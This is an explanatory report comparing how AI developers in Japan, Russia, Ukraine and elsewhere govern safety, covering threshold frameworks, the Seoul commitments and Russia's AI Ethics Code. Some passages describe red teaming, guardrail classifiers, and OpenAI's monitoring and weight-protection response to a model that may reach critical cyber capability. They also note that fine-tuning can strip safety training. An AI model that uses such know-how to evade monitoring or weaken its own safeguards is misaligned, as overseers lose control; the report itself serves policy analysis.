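# How AI developers in Japan, India, Russia, Singapore and other countries govern their own safety

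## What safety self-governance is, and who the developers are

Safety self-governance means the rules, tests and disclosures that an AI developer adopts without a law requiring it to. A company may sign a code of ethics, answer a standard questionnaire about its risk management, run a shared toolkit of tests on its own models, or publish a technical report with a few pages on safety. Some companies go further and publish a capability-threshold framework, a policy that specifies in advance which levels of capability are dangerous and what safeguards the company must have once a model reaches them.

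These frameworks began among frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest general capability of the day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September (Anthropic, 2023). Regional developers, which build models mainly for their own country, region or languages, have mostly used codes, questionnaires and toolkits instead.

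### A threshold and its safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In the biological and chemical area, a model reaches the High level if it gives "novices" (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's security controls must then meet a set standard, and it may not release the model until its safeguards against misuse also meet a set standard. At the next level, Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

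OpenAI has since had to apply the upper level. In August 2026 it tested Astra, then an unreleased model, and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. That level covers, among other things, a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists OpenAI's response: isolated test environments, stronger protection of the model's weights, monitoring of all agentic uses, and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. This partial pause is narrower than the halt in the 2025 text. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether it had by then specified the Critical safeguards, or whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level. Outsiders can still compare the published rule with the announced response,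 which a general promise to develop AI responsibly would not allow.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe this link between threshold and safeguard as an "if-then" relationship. If a measurable sign of risk reaches its threshold, the developer must meet a matching standard of protection, and should pause if it cannot. They scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The criteria are demanding, since those industries have had decades of practice, but a company that copied the best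 practice of each of its peers would still have scored 51%.

Developers also change their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* includes version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the ninth version since 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A regional developer without a framework lacks a rule that outsiders could check. This is a real gap, but having a framework would not have guaranteed much.

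### The Seoul commitments

The broadest attempt to spread such frameworks came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

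Nine of the sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two were from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three were Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of frameworks and signatories, included two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, but no company from Japan, India, Russia or Singapore.

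That absence has limited significance because the commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model falls well short of that standard could have signed without taking on any obligations.

### The developers

Japan has the largest group of developers. The telecommunications company NTT makes tsuzumi 2, a compact model that runs on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Customers mainly install it on their own premises or in private clouds to handle sensitive documents. In May, NTT updated it to read charts and tables (NTT, 2026). NTT was still using it for new projects in the autumn. Telecompaper's *NTT West and Ibaraki City trial private LLM for school administration* reports a trial of the model in public schools that began on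 13 October.

NEC, an electronics and IT company, has a model called cotomi v3, and its competitor Fujitsu has one called Takane 32B. In November 2026, NEC also began selling a service that chooses among several AI models for each request based on confidentiality, difficulty, quality and cost, according to クラウド Watch's *NEC、AIモデルの自動選定によりトークンコストを最適化する「cotomi Gateway」* (2026). The telecommunications group SoftBank relies on its subsidiary SB Intuitions, which developed the Sarashina models, according to SoftBank (2025). The online retailer Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026. codenote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, an informal survey, describes it as the largest Japanese model with downloadable weights, at about 700 billion parameters.

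Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, makes the PLaMo series of models. It worked with NICT, a state research institute, to develop models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters that anyone can download. In March 2026 it released a test version of its own PLaMo 3.0 Prime. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, became known for its methods for merging existing models and for The AI Scientist, a system that automates parts of research.

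Several of these companies have the Japanese government as a customer. Customer Cloud (2026), itself a participant, lists seven models in a trial for the government's internal AI service, including tsuzumi 2, cotomi v3, Takane 32B, Sarashina2 mini and the older PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes one purpose of the trial as creating steady demand for domestic AI through public procurement. The government's requirements may come to matter to these companies as much as any code they sign.

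Most of the Japanese models are small by frontier standards, but two announcements from 2026 point to possible exceptions. On 16 November NTT presented a system that looks for security flaws in source code without sending the code to an outside service. The headline of INTERNET Watch's *NTT、フロンティアAIに迫る脆弱性発見能力を持つソブリン型サイバーセキュリティAI技術を開発* (2026) describes its ability to find such flaws as close to that of frontier AI. Cybersecurity is one of the areas for which OpenAI sets thresholds, so a developer can approach the frontier in a dangerous skill without approaching it in general. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) introduces a joint company with 44 investors, led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, which plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, due to open in June 2028.

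Russia's two main developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, a search company that makes YandexGPT and the assistant Alice. In India, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI trains models for Indian languages, and the government picked it in 2025 to build a national model. Krutrim, started by the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, makes a family of models also called Krutrim. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, makes the Param models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia.

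### Technical terms

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download them. Other people can then run, alter and test the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it or monitor how they use it.

Developers often train downloaded weights further to make a new model. The original is called the base model and the new one a derived model. For example, Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, one of the seven models in the Japanese government trial, comes from the telecommunications company KDDI and its partner ELYZA and is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. Further training can weaken the base model's safety training, so the base developer's test results do not necessarily apply to the derived model.

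Red teaming tests a system for weaknesses by having people or programs try to make it behave harmfully. A guardrail is a filter or separate model that checks what goes into a system and what comes out. In a version Anthropic described in 2024, one classifier examines the user's request and another scores the answer as the model produces it, so the system can intervene partway through a reply. Such guardrails are part of the service around the model, so someone who downloads open weights gets the model without them. A red team that attacks only the finished service may learn little about the underlying model.

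Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Some laws use it to decide which models carry extra duties. The usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from counting. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which adds four.

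In *tsuzumi*, NTT's researchers report that tsuzumi 2 has 28.6 billion parameters and was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or somewhat more because the token count is a minimum.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the active parameters, because each token passes through only some of them. JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026) describes two models that Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) released in April 2026. One is an ordinary model with 8.6 billion parameters. The other is a mixture of experts with about 32 billion, of which about 3 billion are active, judging by its name, "32B-A3B". NII says the training corpus has roughly 12 trillion tokens. If each model went through it once, training took about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the ordinary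 model and about 2.2 × 10²³ for the mixture of experts. Counting all 32 billion parameters would have overstated the second figure about tenfold.

Derived models cause a different confusion. A firm that trains a 70-billion-parameter base model on another 100 billion tokens uses about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Training the base model may have taken a hundred times that, and the derived model inherits most of the resulting capabilities.

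### What each kind of evidence can prove

Developers that sign a safety pledge may not carry it out. The Seoul commitments allow a fair test of this because they gave signatories a deadline, February 2025, to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still lacked a full framework.

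Self-reports go further by describing practice. They include answers to a questionnaire, such as the Hiroshima reporting framework run by the OECD, and the safety pages of a company's own technical reports. They establish only what the company claims to do. Stelling and colleagues give a similar warning about their scores, noting that documented commitments may not match what a company does. A self-report is more convincing when it includes something the company would have preferred not to disclose. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and admitted, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic could report it only because the policy had set a fixed interval for evaluations.

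A self-test measures a model's behaviour under conditions the developer chose, including the questions, the language, the version of the model and the models it is compared with. For example, NTT calls tsuzumi 2 world-class at reading Japanese business documents, but compares it with models of similar size. That comparison is reasonable for a buyer with one GPU but would be a poor basis for a claim about risk. Results also depend on how much effort the developer puts into bringing out the model's abilities. Anthropic conceded in its 2024 review that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling many answers and keeping the best. Such omissions can make a model look less capable than it is, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether this has happened.

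Independent tests are the strongest of these kinds of evidence about a model, because the developer does not select the behaviour they show. They are weaker evidence about a company, since getting a harmful answer out of a model does not reveal who approved its release. Tests also vary in how independent they are. OpenAI planned for government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test Astra, so the company still decided who had access. A university laboratory can download an open-weight model without asking the developer for access, and run any tests it likes in any language.

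## Russia's AI Ethics Code and how Sber, Yandex and others apply it

Russia's AI developers govern themselves mainly through the AI Ethics Code, a signed pledge. President Vladimir Putin called for such a code in December 2020. The AI Alliance wrote it with the Economic Development Ministry and the government's Analytical Center, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The Alliance's members are Sber, Yandex, the internet company VK, the telecommunications operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor. All six signed the code on 26 October 2021, along with state companies such as Rosatom and Rostelecom.

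HSE University in Moscow, whose experts helped draft the Code, reported that about 500 specialists took part. The AI Alliance also credits the Presidential Administration with supporting the work. Joining is voluntary, but the companies wrote the Code at the president's request and with the government's help.

### What signatories agree to

The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) is the original text in English, and its *AI Ethics Code* (2023) is an international version. Both cover only civil AI and exclude anything that legislation or technical regulations already govern, so each new law on AI narrows the Code's scope. The Code applies to developers, data suppliers, manufacturers, operators, customers and the people who write AI regulations.

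The code's principles fall under six headings. Signatories should put human rights first, accept responsibility for what they make, keep people answerable for the results, use systems for their intended purpose, put developing the technology above competition, and give honest information about capabilities and risks. In the 2023 version, most clauses are advisory and use "should" or "are encouraged to". The phrase "AI Actors must" occurs three times, in requirements to obey the law, handle data lawfully and securely, and use AI systems as intended.

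One stricter clause bans any system "capable of purposefully causing harm" to people, property or the environment. The 2021 version called such uses unacceptable, and the 2023 version prohibits them. Neither version gives a test for deciding which systems have this capability. The clause might cover a general-purpose model that can help write malicious software if read literally, but only systems built to do damage if read narrowly.

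The Code encourages signatories to assess a system's risks over its whole life, including its effects on human rights, and to keep monitoring for problems in the long term. The effort should be proportional to the risk, but the Code does not define risk levels. For critical applications, it recommends bringing in a neutral third party or an official body "in special cases", as long as this does not harm the system's performance or security and protects the developer's trade secrets. This leaves the developer to judge whether its case is special and whether an outside assessor would endanger its secrets.

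The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is also conditional. The Code encourages disclosure when an interaction affects human rights or critical areas of people's lives, and recommends letting the user end the interaction. The commission that runs the Code has rejected a universal rule. In the FAQ on the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website, it calls disclosure desirable but argues that in many situations it may be unjustified or the facts may already be obvious. An ordinary customer-service bot might or might not meet the Code's conditions for disclosure.

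The code is firmer on human responsibility. A person or legal entity must always answer for the consequences of an AI system, and signatories should not hand moral choices to machines. People should also be able to cancel or prevent a system's socially and legally significant decisions, but only where this is "reasonably applicable". In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva, then head of the digital solutions department at the agency Polylog, questioned what that phrase meant and argued that the market needed clearer, more specific rules, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. The 2023 version of the code kept the phrase.

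The clause closest to frontier developers' concerns is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself, but the text under the heading does not mention self-improvement. It encourages signatories to cooperate in studying how universal AI might be built and in preventing its potential threats, and it places the use of such AI under state control. The 2021 version calls this AI "strong" and the 2023 version calls it "general". Neither defines the term, so a developer cannot tell from the Code when its model has reached that level. State control covers only use, whereas reaching OpenAI's Critical level can halt a model's development.

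Other edits made the Code easier to export. The 2023 version replaced Russian legislation with "national legislation" and dropped two references to national priorities.

### Officers, commission and register

Organisations apply to join through the commission, which considers each application and keeps a public register of members. A new member should appoint an AI ethics officer on joining or within two months. The officer is responsible for carrying out the Code inside the organisation and is its contact for ethical questions. Members can also set up internal ethics commissions for difficult cases.

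The commission and the officers can create working groups. The Code's website lists seven, on risk assessment, good practices, the Code's effectiveness, medicine, education, justice and journalism. The group on practices collects examples of how members have dealt with ethical problems. Under the Code, the collection can include bad examples as well as good ones, and the public should have access to it.

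This work has produced a good deal of guidance that officers can draw on. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025), written to promote the Code before a signing ceremony, lists guidelines on digital replicas, recommender systems and autonomous transport, and a separate code for healthcare. It also describes a 2024 white paper in which more than 90 experts discussed 42 issues.

Enforcement is much weaker. The group on effectiveness is responsible for setting compliance criteria and assessing members against them, but it includes employees of signatories such as Sber and the software company Naumen. Anyone can report an unethical use of AI through the website. The commission promises to reply and can ask signatories for information, but the Code has no procedure for warning, suspending or expelling a member.

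The website's long list of past events includes signings, awards, recommendations and meetings, but no censure or removal of a signatory. The commission may have dealt with problems privately, but the register does not show which signatories follow the Code and which ignore it.

### Counting the signatories

A year after the code's launch, 113 organisations had signed it (AI Alliance, *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*). The total passed 200 by September 2023 (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin*, 2023) and 370 during 2024 (AI Alliance, *AEF 2024*, 2024).

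On 18 September 2024, 423 organisations signed the code at a technology congress in Russia, roughly doubling the number of signatories to 820, according to the AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). The headline of DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) gives only the 423, which readers could mistake for the total.

Ten organisations signed separately that day, but most of the new members seem to have joined through two industry associations, RUSSOFT and an association of AI laboratories. The Alliance calls these members associate signatories. They declare support for the Code but cannot take part in the network of ethics officers or in the commission's work, so Global Digital Forum's statement that each signatory appoints an officer cannot be right for them.

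In June 2025 the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) reported more than 900 signatories, over 80 of them foreign. The Alliance's list of Russian signatories from October 2025, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, is numbered up to 453, and its foreign list, *Иностранные подписанты* (2025), up to 84. Together they contain about 540 entries, at least 360 fewer than the reported total. Members of associations could account for the difference, since the Russian list gives RUSSOFT and the laboratories' association one entry each.

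The Russian list of members includes Sber and Yandex, as well as a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd and a research institute for soybeans. Rosatom's Technical Academy appears twice. The latest total on the Code's website is 1,294, which is undated and doesn't separate full from associate members. The total is a poor measure of how many Russian developers have accepted the rules, because the Code also covers users, so organisations such as the puppet theatre can reasonably join.

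Foreign membership also has a diplomatic purpose. Russia's official AI strategy includes promoting Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad, according to *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025). Thirty-three organisations from 22 countries joined in June 2025, many of them African. The growth in foreign membership therefore partly reflects Russian outreach.

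### Sber and Yandex

Employees of the two largest developers, Sber and Yandex, hold several of the posts that run the Code. Andrey Neznamov, who heads Sber's Center for Human-Centric AI, chairs the commission and belongs to the groups on risk, practices, effectiveness and justice. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for the development of AI technologies, leads the group on practices, and his colleague Alexander Gavrilin belongs to that group and the one on risk. They know the technology better than most signatories do, which is a good reason to involve them. But their involvement also means that the companies with the most at stake help write the guidance, and that Sber helps judge who has followed it.

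The Alliance has supplemented the Code with a declaration on generative AI, which Global Digital Forum lists alongside declarations on exports and general-purpose robots. Neither the Code nor the generative AI declaration requires Sber or Yandex to publish safety tests of GigaChat or YandexGPT. Members should give users reliable information about a system's harms and limits, and use comparable methods when measuring systems against each other. They do not have to publish red-teaming results or their threat models, which describe the attacks a developer expects.

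The Code also has no rule about which questions a chatbot may refuse, or whether its developer has to disclose the topics it blocks. The clause on discrimination mentions political views, but it concerns algorithms that sort people into groups. A model could avoid a political subject without clearly breaking the Code. A developer's signature is therefore not evidence that its model does or doesn't filter political content. Researchers can measure such filtering only by asking Russian and foreign models the same questions and comparing the answers.

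Developers can seek voluntary certification through Intellimetrics, which tests AI systems against national standards. Neznamov and colleagues, who describe the scheme, expect it to guarantee that algorithms perform as advertised. That would be useful to buyers, but it would not rule out a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

Yandex works under much stricter rules when it tests driverless cars. The tests take place in a regulatory sandbox, a legal regime that lifts some ordinary rules for an experiment and imposes special conditions in return. As Neznamov and colleagues explain, its cars may travel in designated parts of Moscow, Innopolis and the Sirius territory with a test driver in a front seat. In Innopolis and at the Skolkovo Innovation Center, they may travel empty if a remote operator stays in control. Under a 2024 law, companies in such sandboxes must insure themselves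 against harm to people or property, and a commission examines how any harm occurred.

None of this follows from signing the Code. Yandex has duties for its cars that an inspector could check on the road. The Code sets no equivalent duties for Yandex's chatbot, even though the same commission has published recommendations on both kinds of system.

### The Bank of Russia's code for finance

Sber is a bank as well as a developer, so it also falls under the AI code that the Bank of Russia sent to financial institutions in July 2025. According to the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), the code is advisory and rests on human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Stanislav Korop, then acting director of the central bank's financial technology department, said the central bank had studied regulation abroad and considered soft rules the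 best option for Russia at this stage.

The Bank of Russia's *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (Code of Ethics for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market) is more specific than the national Code. Under it, a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans, for example, should tell customers that AI is involved unless this is obvious, let them deal with an employee instead, and have an employee review the decision if a customer asks. The system should not use nationality, language, race, party membership or religion. The bank should also choose measures of quality and test the system against them, both during development and regularly once it is in use.

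The bank should then enter the system in a central register and give it a risk level based on factors such as the number of customers, the losses a failure could cause, how well its decisions can be explained, and whether an outside company built the model. If the risk is high, employees should supervise the system's decisions. When something goes wrong, the bank should record in an incident database what happened, the circumstances and the steps it took. It should also have staff ready to take over important functions if the AI becomes unavailable.

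A bank that did all this would have records that a supervisor could inspect. It would still choose its own quality measures and risk levels, and the code does not recommend publishing either. The code may also affect companies other than banks, since it recommends that banks ensure compliance by contractors the central bank does not supervise. A technology company that supplies a bank with a model could face these rules through its contract.

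In May 2026, the Bank of Russia confirmed that it would continue soft regulation. Its *AI in finance* (2026) states that the market already follows the recommendations, but does not report how many institutions do so or which parts they have adopted. The bank planned to compile best practices with financial institutions during 2026. This would not show how many institutions have done nothing, because the examples would come from the most willing ones.

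### The 2026 law on large models

Russia had no general AI law when Neznamov and colleagues wrote in 2025, although public discussion of a draft had begun that February. In June 2026, the government was considering a bill of 13 articles that covered only large foundation models with more than a billion parameters. The government had cut the original bill heavily, according to ServerNews' *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026). BFM.ru's *«Многие опасения бизнеса были услышаны»* ("Many of business's concerns were heard", 2026) called the new version much softer.

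The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 8 July. It creates the legal categories of "sovereign" and "national" models and sets general rules for large models (РАПСИ, *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ*, 2026). According to Мельникова's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать* (2026), the law would take effect in September if the upper house and the president approved it, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027.

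The bill's threshold of one billion parameters is low, and even NTT's compact tsuzumi 2 is far above it. To meet the bill's definition, a model must also perform many different tasks at a level comparable to human intellectual work and serve as a basis for other software. These criteria determine which models the law covers, but they do not identify dangerous capabilities or the safeguards those would require.

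The Code covers only questions that legislation leaves open, so the law's binding rules for large models reduce what it governs at companies such as Sber and Yandex, even if membership remains voluntary. Мельникова also mentions ethical norms in the law, so some of what the Code covers may become legally binding. The Code would keep more of its role for smaller models and for organisations that use AI without developing it.

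The law may also change which behaviour Russian developers treat as safe. Агентство «Москва»'s *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* reports that the bill, at its first reading, provided for state support for sovereign and national models to secure technological independence and preserve traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. The headline of CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026) presents support for those values as the aim of the regulation. The Code already lists moral, spiritual and cultural values among those that signatories should preserve, but it has no support programme tied to them. A developer that wants state support now has a stronger reason to make its model's answers fit those values. That could lead to more filtering without making the model less able to help an attacker.

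### Arguments over the Code

Supporters can point to the range of organisations the Code covers. Capability-threshold frameworks bind a few companies that build very advanced models, while many of the harms in the Code, such as discrimination or careless use of personal data, can occur at a hospital or bank that buys its AI from someone else. Another advantage is that each full member should have an officer responsible for the Code, which makes it harder for staff to assume that ethics is somebody else's job. But the Code does not require companies to publish the officer's name or give the officer power to stop a release.

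The Code also offers a reason to join, since others may consider membership and compliance when they support or deal with a signatory. This could reward good conduct, but membership is much easier to verify than compliance, so a company might gain most of the benefit just by signing.

Neznamov and colleagues defend Russia's mix of law, ethics and technical standards as a way to protect the public without holding back innovation. All three work at Sber, which helped build the system they are defending. They cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. But Russia had no general AI law in those years, so the answers cannot show how developers would react to one.

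The voluntary Code could also lead to binding rules. At the 2021 signing, Ruslan Ibragimov of HSE University predicted that its provisions would be incorporated into technical standards and law. In 2024, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova suggested that they could become the basis for federal legislation. Recommender systems are already covered by both voluntary guidance from the commission and a 2023 law, which requires websites to disclose their use of such systems and publish a document explaining them. This shows that Russia can turn a general wish for transparency into a specific legal duty, though it does not prove that the Code led to the law.

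Critics have good reason to worry about the Code's closeness to the state. Government bodies helped to write it, state companies were among the first to sign it, and its clause on advanced AI gives the state control without limiting what the state may do. The Code excludes military systems, and the 2026 bill likewise allowed separate rules for defence, state security and criminal investigations. In February 2026, Putin created a presidential commission on AI development (*Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development*, Business Magazine, 2026). Companies in this position are unlikely to use the Code to resist a government request.

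A pledge can be meaningful even when governments are involved. Governments also organised the Seoul commitments, and outsiders could check which companies had kept them. The Russian commission could allow a similar check by publishing the effectiveness group's assessment of each developer by name, including Sber and Yandex.

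## Voluntary codes in Ukraine, Israel, Brazil and other smaller ecosystems

Unlike the Russian Code, Ukraine's voluntary AI code has a procedure for expelling a company that breaks it. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, an expert committee attached to it, and the Ukrainian non-profit Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM) initiated the code, which dates from December 2024. In June 2025, fourteen companies founded a self-regulatory organisation to put the code into practice and monitor compliance.

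In its White Paper on AI regulation, published in June 2024, the ministry had explained why it wanted voluntary rules before a law. A law would need a regulator to enforce it, and the ministry thought it extremely unlikely that Ukraine could find the money and staff for one during the war. It proposed two or three years of preparation, followed by a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. In the meantime, codes of conduct would go further than official recommendations but rely on companies' concern for their reputations. The ministry had no authority to demand reports, so it asked readers to suggest ways of monitoring the signatories.

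### What the code requires

The *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has eight principles, covering risk management, safety and robustness, privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight, public awareness and intellectual property. Each principle opens with a general duty and then lists measures that compliance "may include". Most of the practical content is in these optional lists.

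For example, companies must take "appropriate measures" to protect users and keep their systems reliable. Testing a system on varied tasks before deployment is optional, and companies may choose the methods. Other optional measures include checking for security risks and discriminatory bias before release, recording security incidents, preparing crisis protocols and publishing details of tests. A signatory that did all this would have a respectable safety process, but it could skip most of these measures and still comply, and no clause describes a test result that should stop a release.

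The code is stricter when an AI system's decision has legal or other significant consequences for a user. The company must then make it possible for a person to review and correct the decision, and for the user to challenge it.

Even the duties have a broad exception. Companies apply the principles only within the limits of their internal policies, confidentiality agreements and other contracts, so a company could in theory cite its own policy as a reason for not applying a principle. The code also excludes national security and defence. The White Paper says that restricting military AI would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not restrict its own.

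The code requires very little of companies in its initial phase. A company complies if it carries out at least one example from the principles during the reporting period and describes it in its report. Staff training in digital security is one of the listed examples, so a single course could be enough. The code does not specify when the initial phase ends.

### The companies

The founding memorandum of 30 June 2025 (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) describes the fourteen founders. Several are consumer businesses that use AI in their products, such as the writing assistant Grammarly, the ride-hailing service Uklon, the tutoring platform Preply and the housing site LUN. Others include MacPaw, which makes software for Apple devices, SoftServe, a large software developer and consultancy, and LetsData, which uses AI to detect hostile information campaigns. DroneUA integrates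 drones and robotics, and any military work it does would fall outside the code.

None of these descriptions mentions training a general-purpose language model. Most of the founders face more immediate risks from biased decisions or careless handling of personal data than from a model that helps someone build a weapon, and the code reflects that. Ukraine does have its own language model, Syayvo, which was in closed testing in 2026, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*.

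A company can also sign the code without joining the organisation. The Ukrainian text of the code lists several signatories that are not among the founders, including Artellence, Vodafone Ukraine and Berta. They have the same reporting duty as members but no vote. To sign, a company must show that it works with AI, and an in-house team or even regular participation in conferences can be enough. To become a member, it also needs a letter of recommendation from an existing member. The ministry still counted fourteen companies in June 2026, according to dev.ua, so the organisation does not seem to have grown in its first year.

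### Reports, reviewers and sanctions

Under the memorandum, every signatory must report at least once a year, by 31 January, on how it applied the code in the previous year. The report should describe the company's control mechanisms and any violations it found. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, a trade body for technology companies, together run the organisation's secretariat, which reviews the reports and can recommend improvements. Monitoring can also include audits. CEDEM is the more independent of the two, but it helped initiate the code, so both have some interest in its success.

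If the secretariat finds a violation, it can issue a warning with a deadline, or demand corrective action and extra reports. It can propose expulsion if a company ignores these demands or breaks the code at least twice, and any member can propose expelling another. The accused company may explain itself, and the members then decide by simple majority. An expelled member has 15 days to appeal, but the same members decide the appeal.

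Every member that votes to expel another must sign the minutes or confirm its vote in writing. This could make companies reluctant to vote against a peer, because there are so few members and some may do business with each other. An expelled company would lose only its place in a voluntary scheme and some of its reputation, since the organisation cannot fine anyone or take a product off the market.

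The companies developed the reporting form themselves, according to the IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025). The form asks for the name, position and email address of the person responsible for ethical AI. For each principle, the company indicates whether it applies and lists the internal documents that govern it, with the date of their last review. The company then describes its plans for the next year and can optionally name an independent third party that has confirmed the report.

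The form leaves out much of what the other documents call for. It has no field for violations or control mechanisms, which the memorandum requires, or for difficulties in complying, which companies are asked to report under the code. It also has no field for test results or security incidents. A company could complete it correctly and reveal little more than that it has a safety policy and when it last reviewed that policy. The IT Ukraine Association presents the form as a way to evaluate how far companies apply the principles in practice. A list of policies cannot show that, although the secretariat can ask for more information and might learn a good deal if it does.

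It is also unclear who should see the reports. The IT Ukraine Association said companies must report publicly. Under the code, companies share their reports with other signatories and separately publish something each year, which can be a blog post, about their work on the code. The memorandum requires companies to send their reports to the secretariat but not to publish them.

The first reports were due on 31 January 2026, and no company's report appears to be public. CEDEM's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeats the yearly reporting requirement but does not mention how many companies have reported or what the reviewers concluded. This omission is weak evidence of a problem, because the document covers CEDEM's work in 2025, before the first deadline. All fourteen companies may have reported on time, but outsiders cannot tell, which weakens a scheme that depends on reputation.

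### Preparing companies for EU rules

Ukraine wants to join the EU and expects to adopt its AI rules, but the White Paper also makes a commercial case for preparing early. In a survey of 219 AI companies working in Ukraine, 125 had their headquarters abroad and 34 built AI products jointly with others or supplied parts of them. European companies would find it hard to work with a Ukrainian partner whose part of a product broke EU law, so many Ukrainian developers will have to meet the EU's requirements whatever their own parliament does.

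The code gives these companies some useful practice, since a company that appoints a responsible person and keeps its policies up to date will have less to do when binding rules arrive. But according to the White Paper, the first step towards compliance is to work out how much risk a product poses to human rights, because the legal requirements depend on it. Under the code, companies should also match their efforts to the level of risk, using a classification from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The reporting form has no question about a system's risk level, so the secretariat could review a report without learning whether the company had assessed it.

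The government's regulatory sandbox prepares developers more directly. The White Paper describes it as a programme in which experts check AI products against the full range of future requirements. In its first year it received 90 applications, and 15 products passed an audit involving 23 experts, according to dev.ua. Passing the audit is better evidence of readiness than signing a voluntary code, though only for those 15 products.

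The ministry's timetable for the law has changed more than its overall plan. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Regulation* schedules both the promotion of voluntary codes and work on the law until 2026. In June 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, said it would be difficult to regulate AI as the EU does because Ukraine's market was not developed enough to need strict rules, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). That October, the ministry's *AI regulation* (2025) set targets of a culture of self-regulation by 2027 and EU standards in Ukrainian law by 2030.

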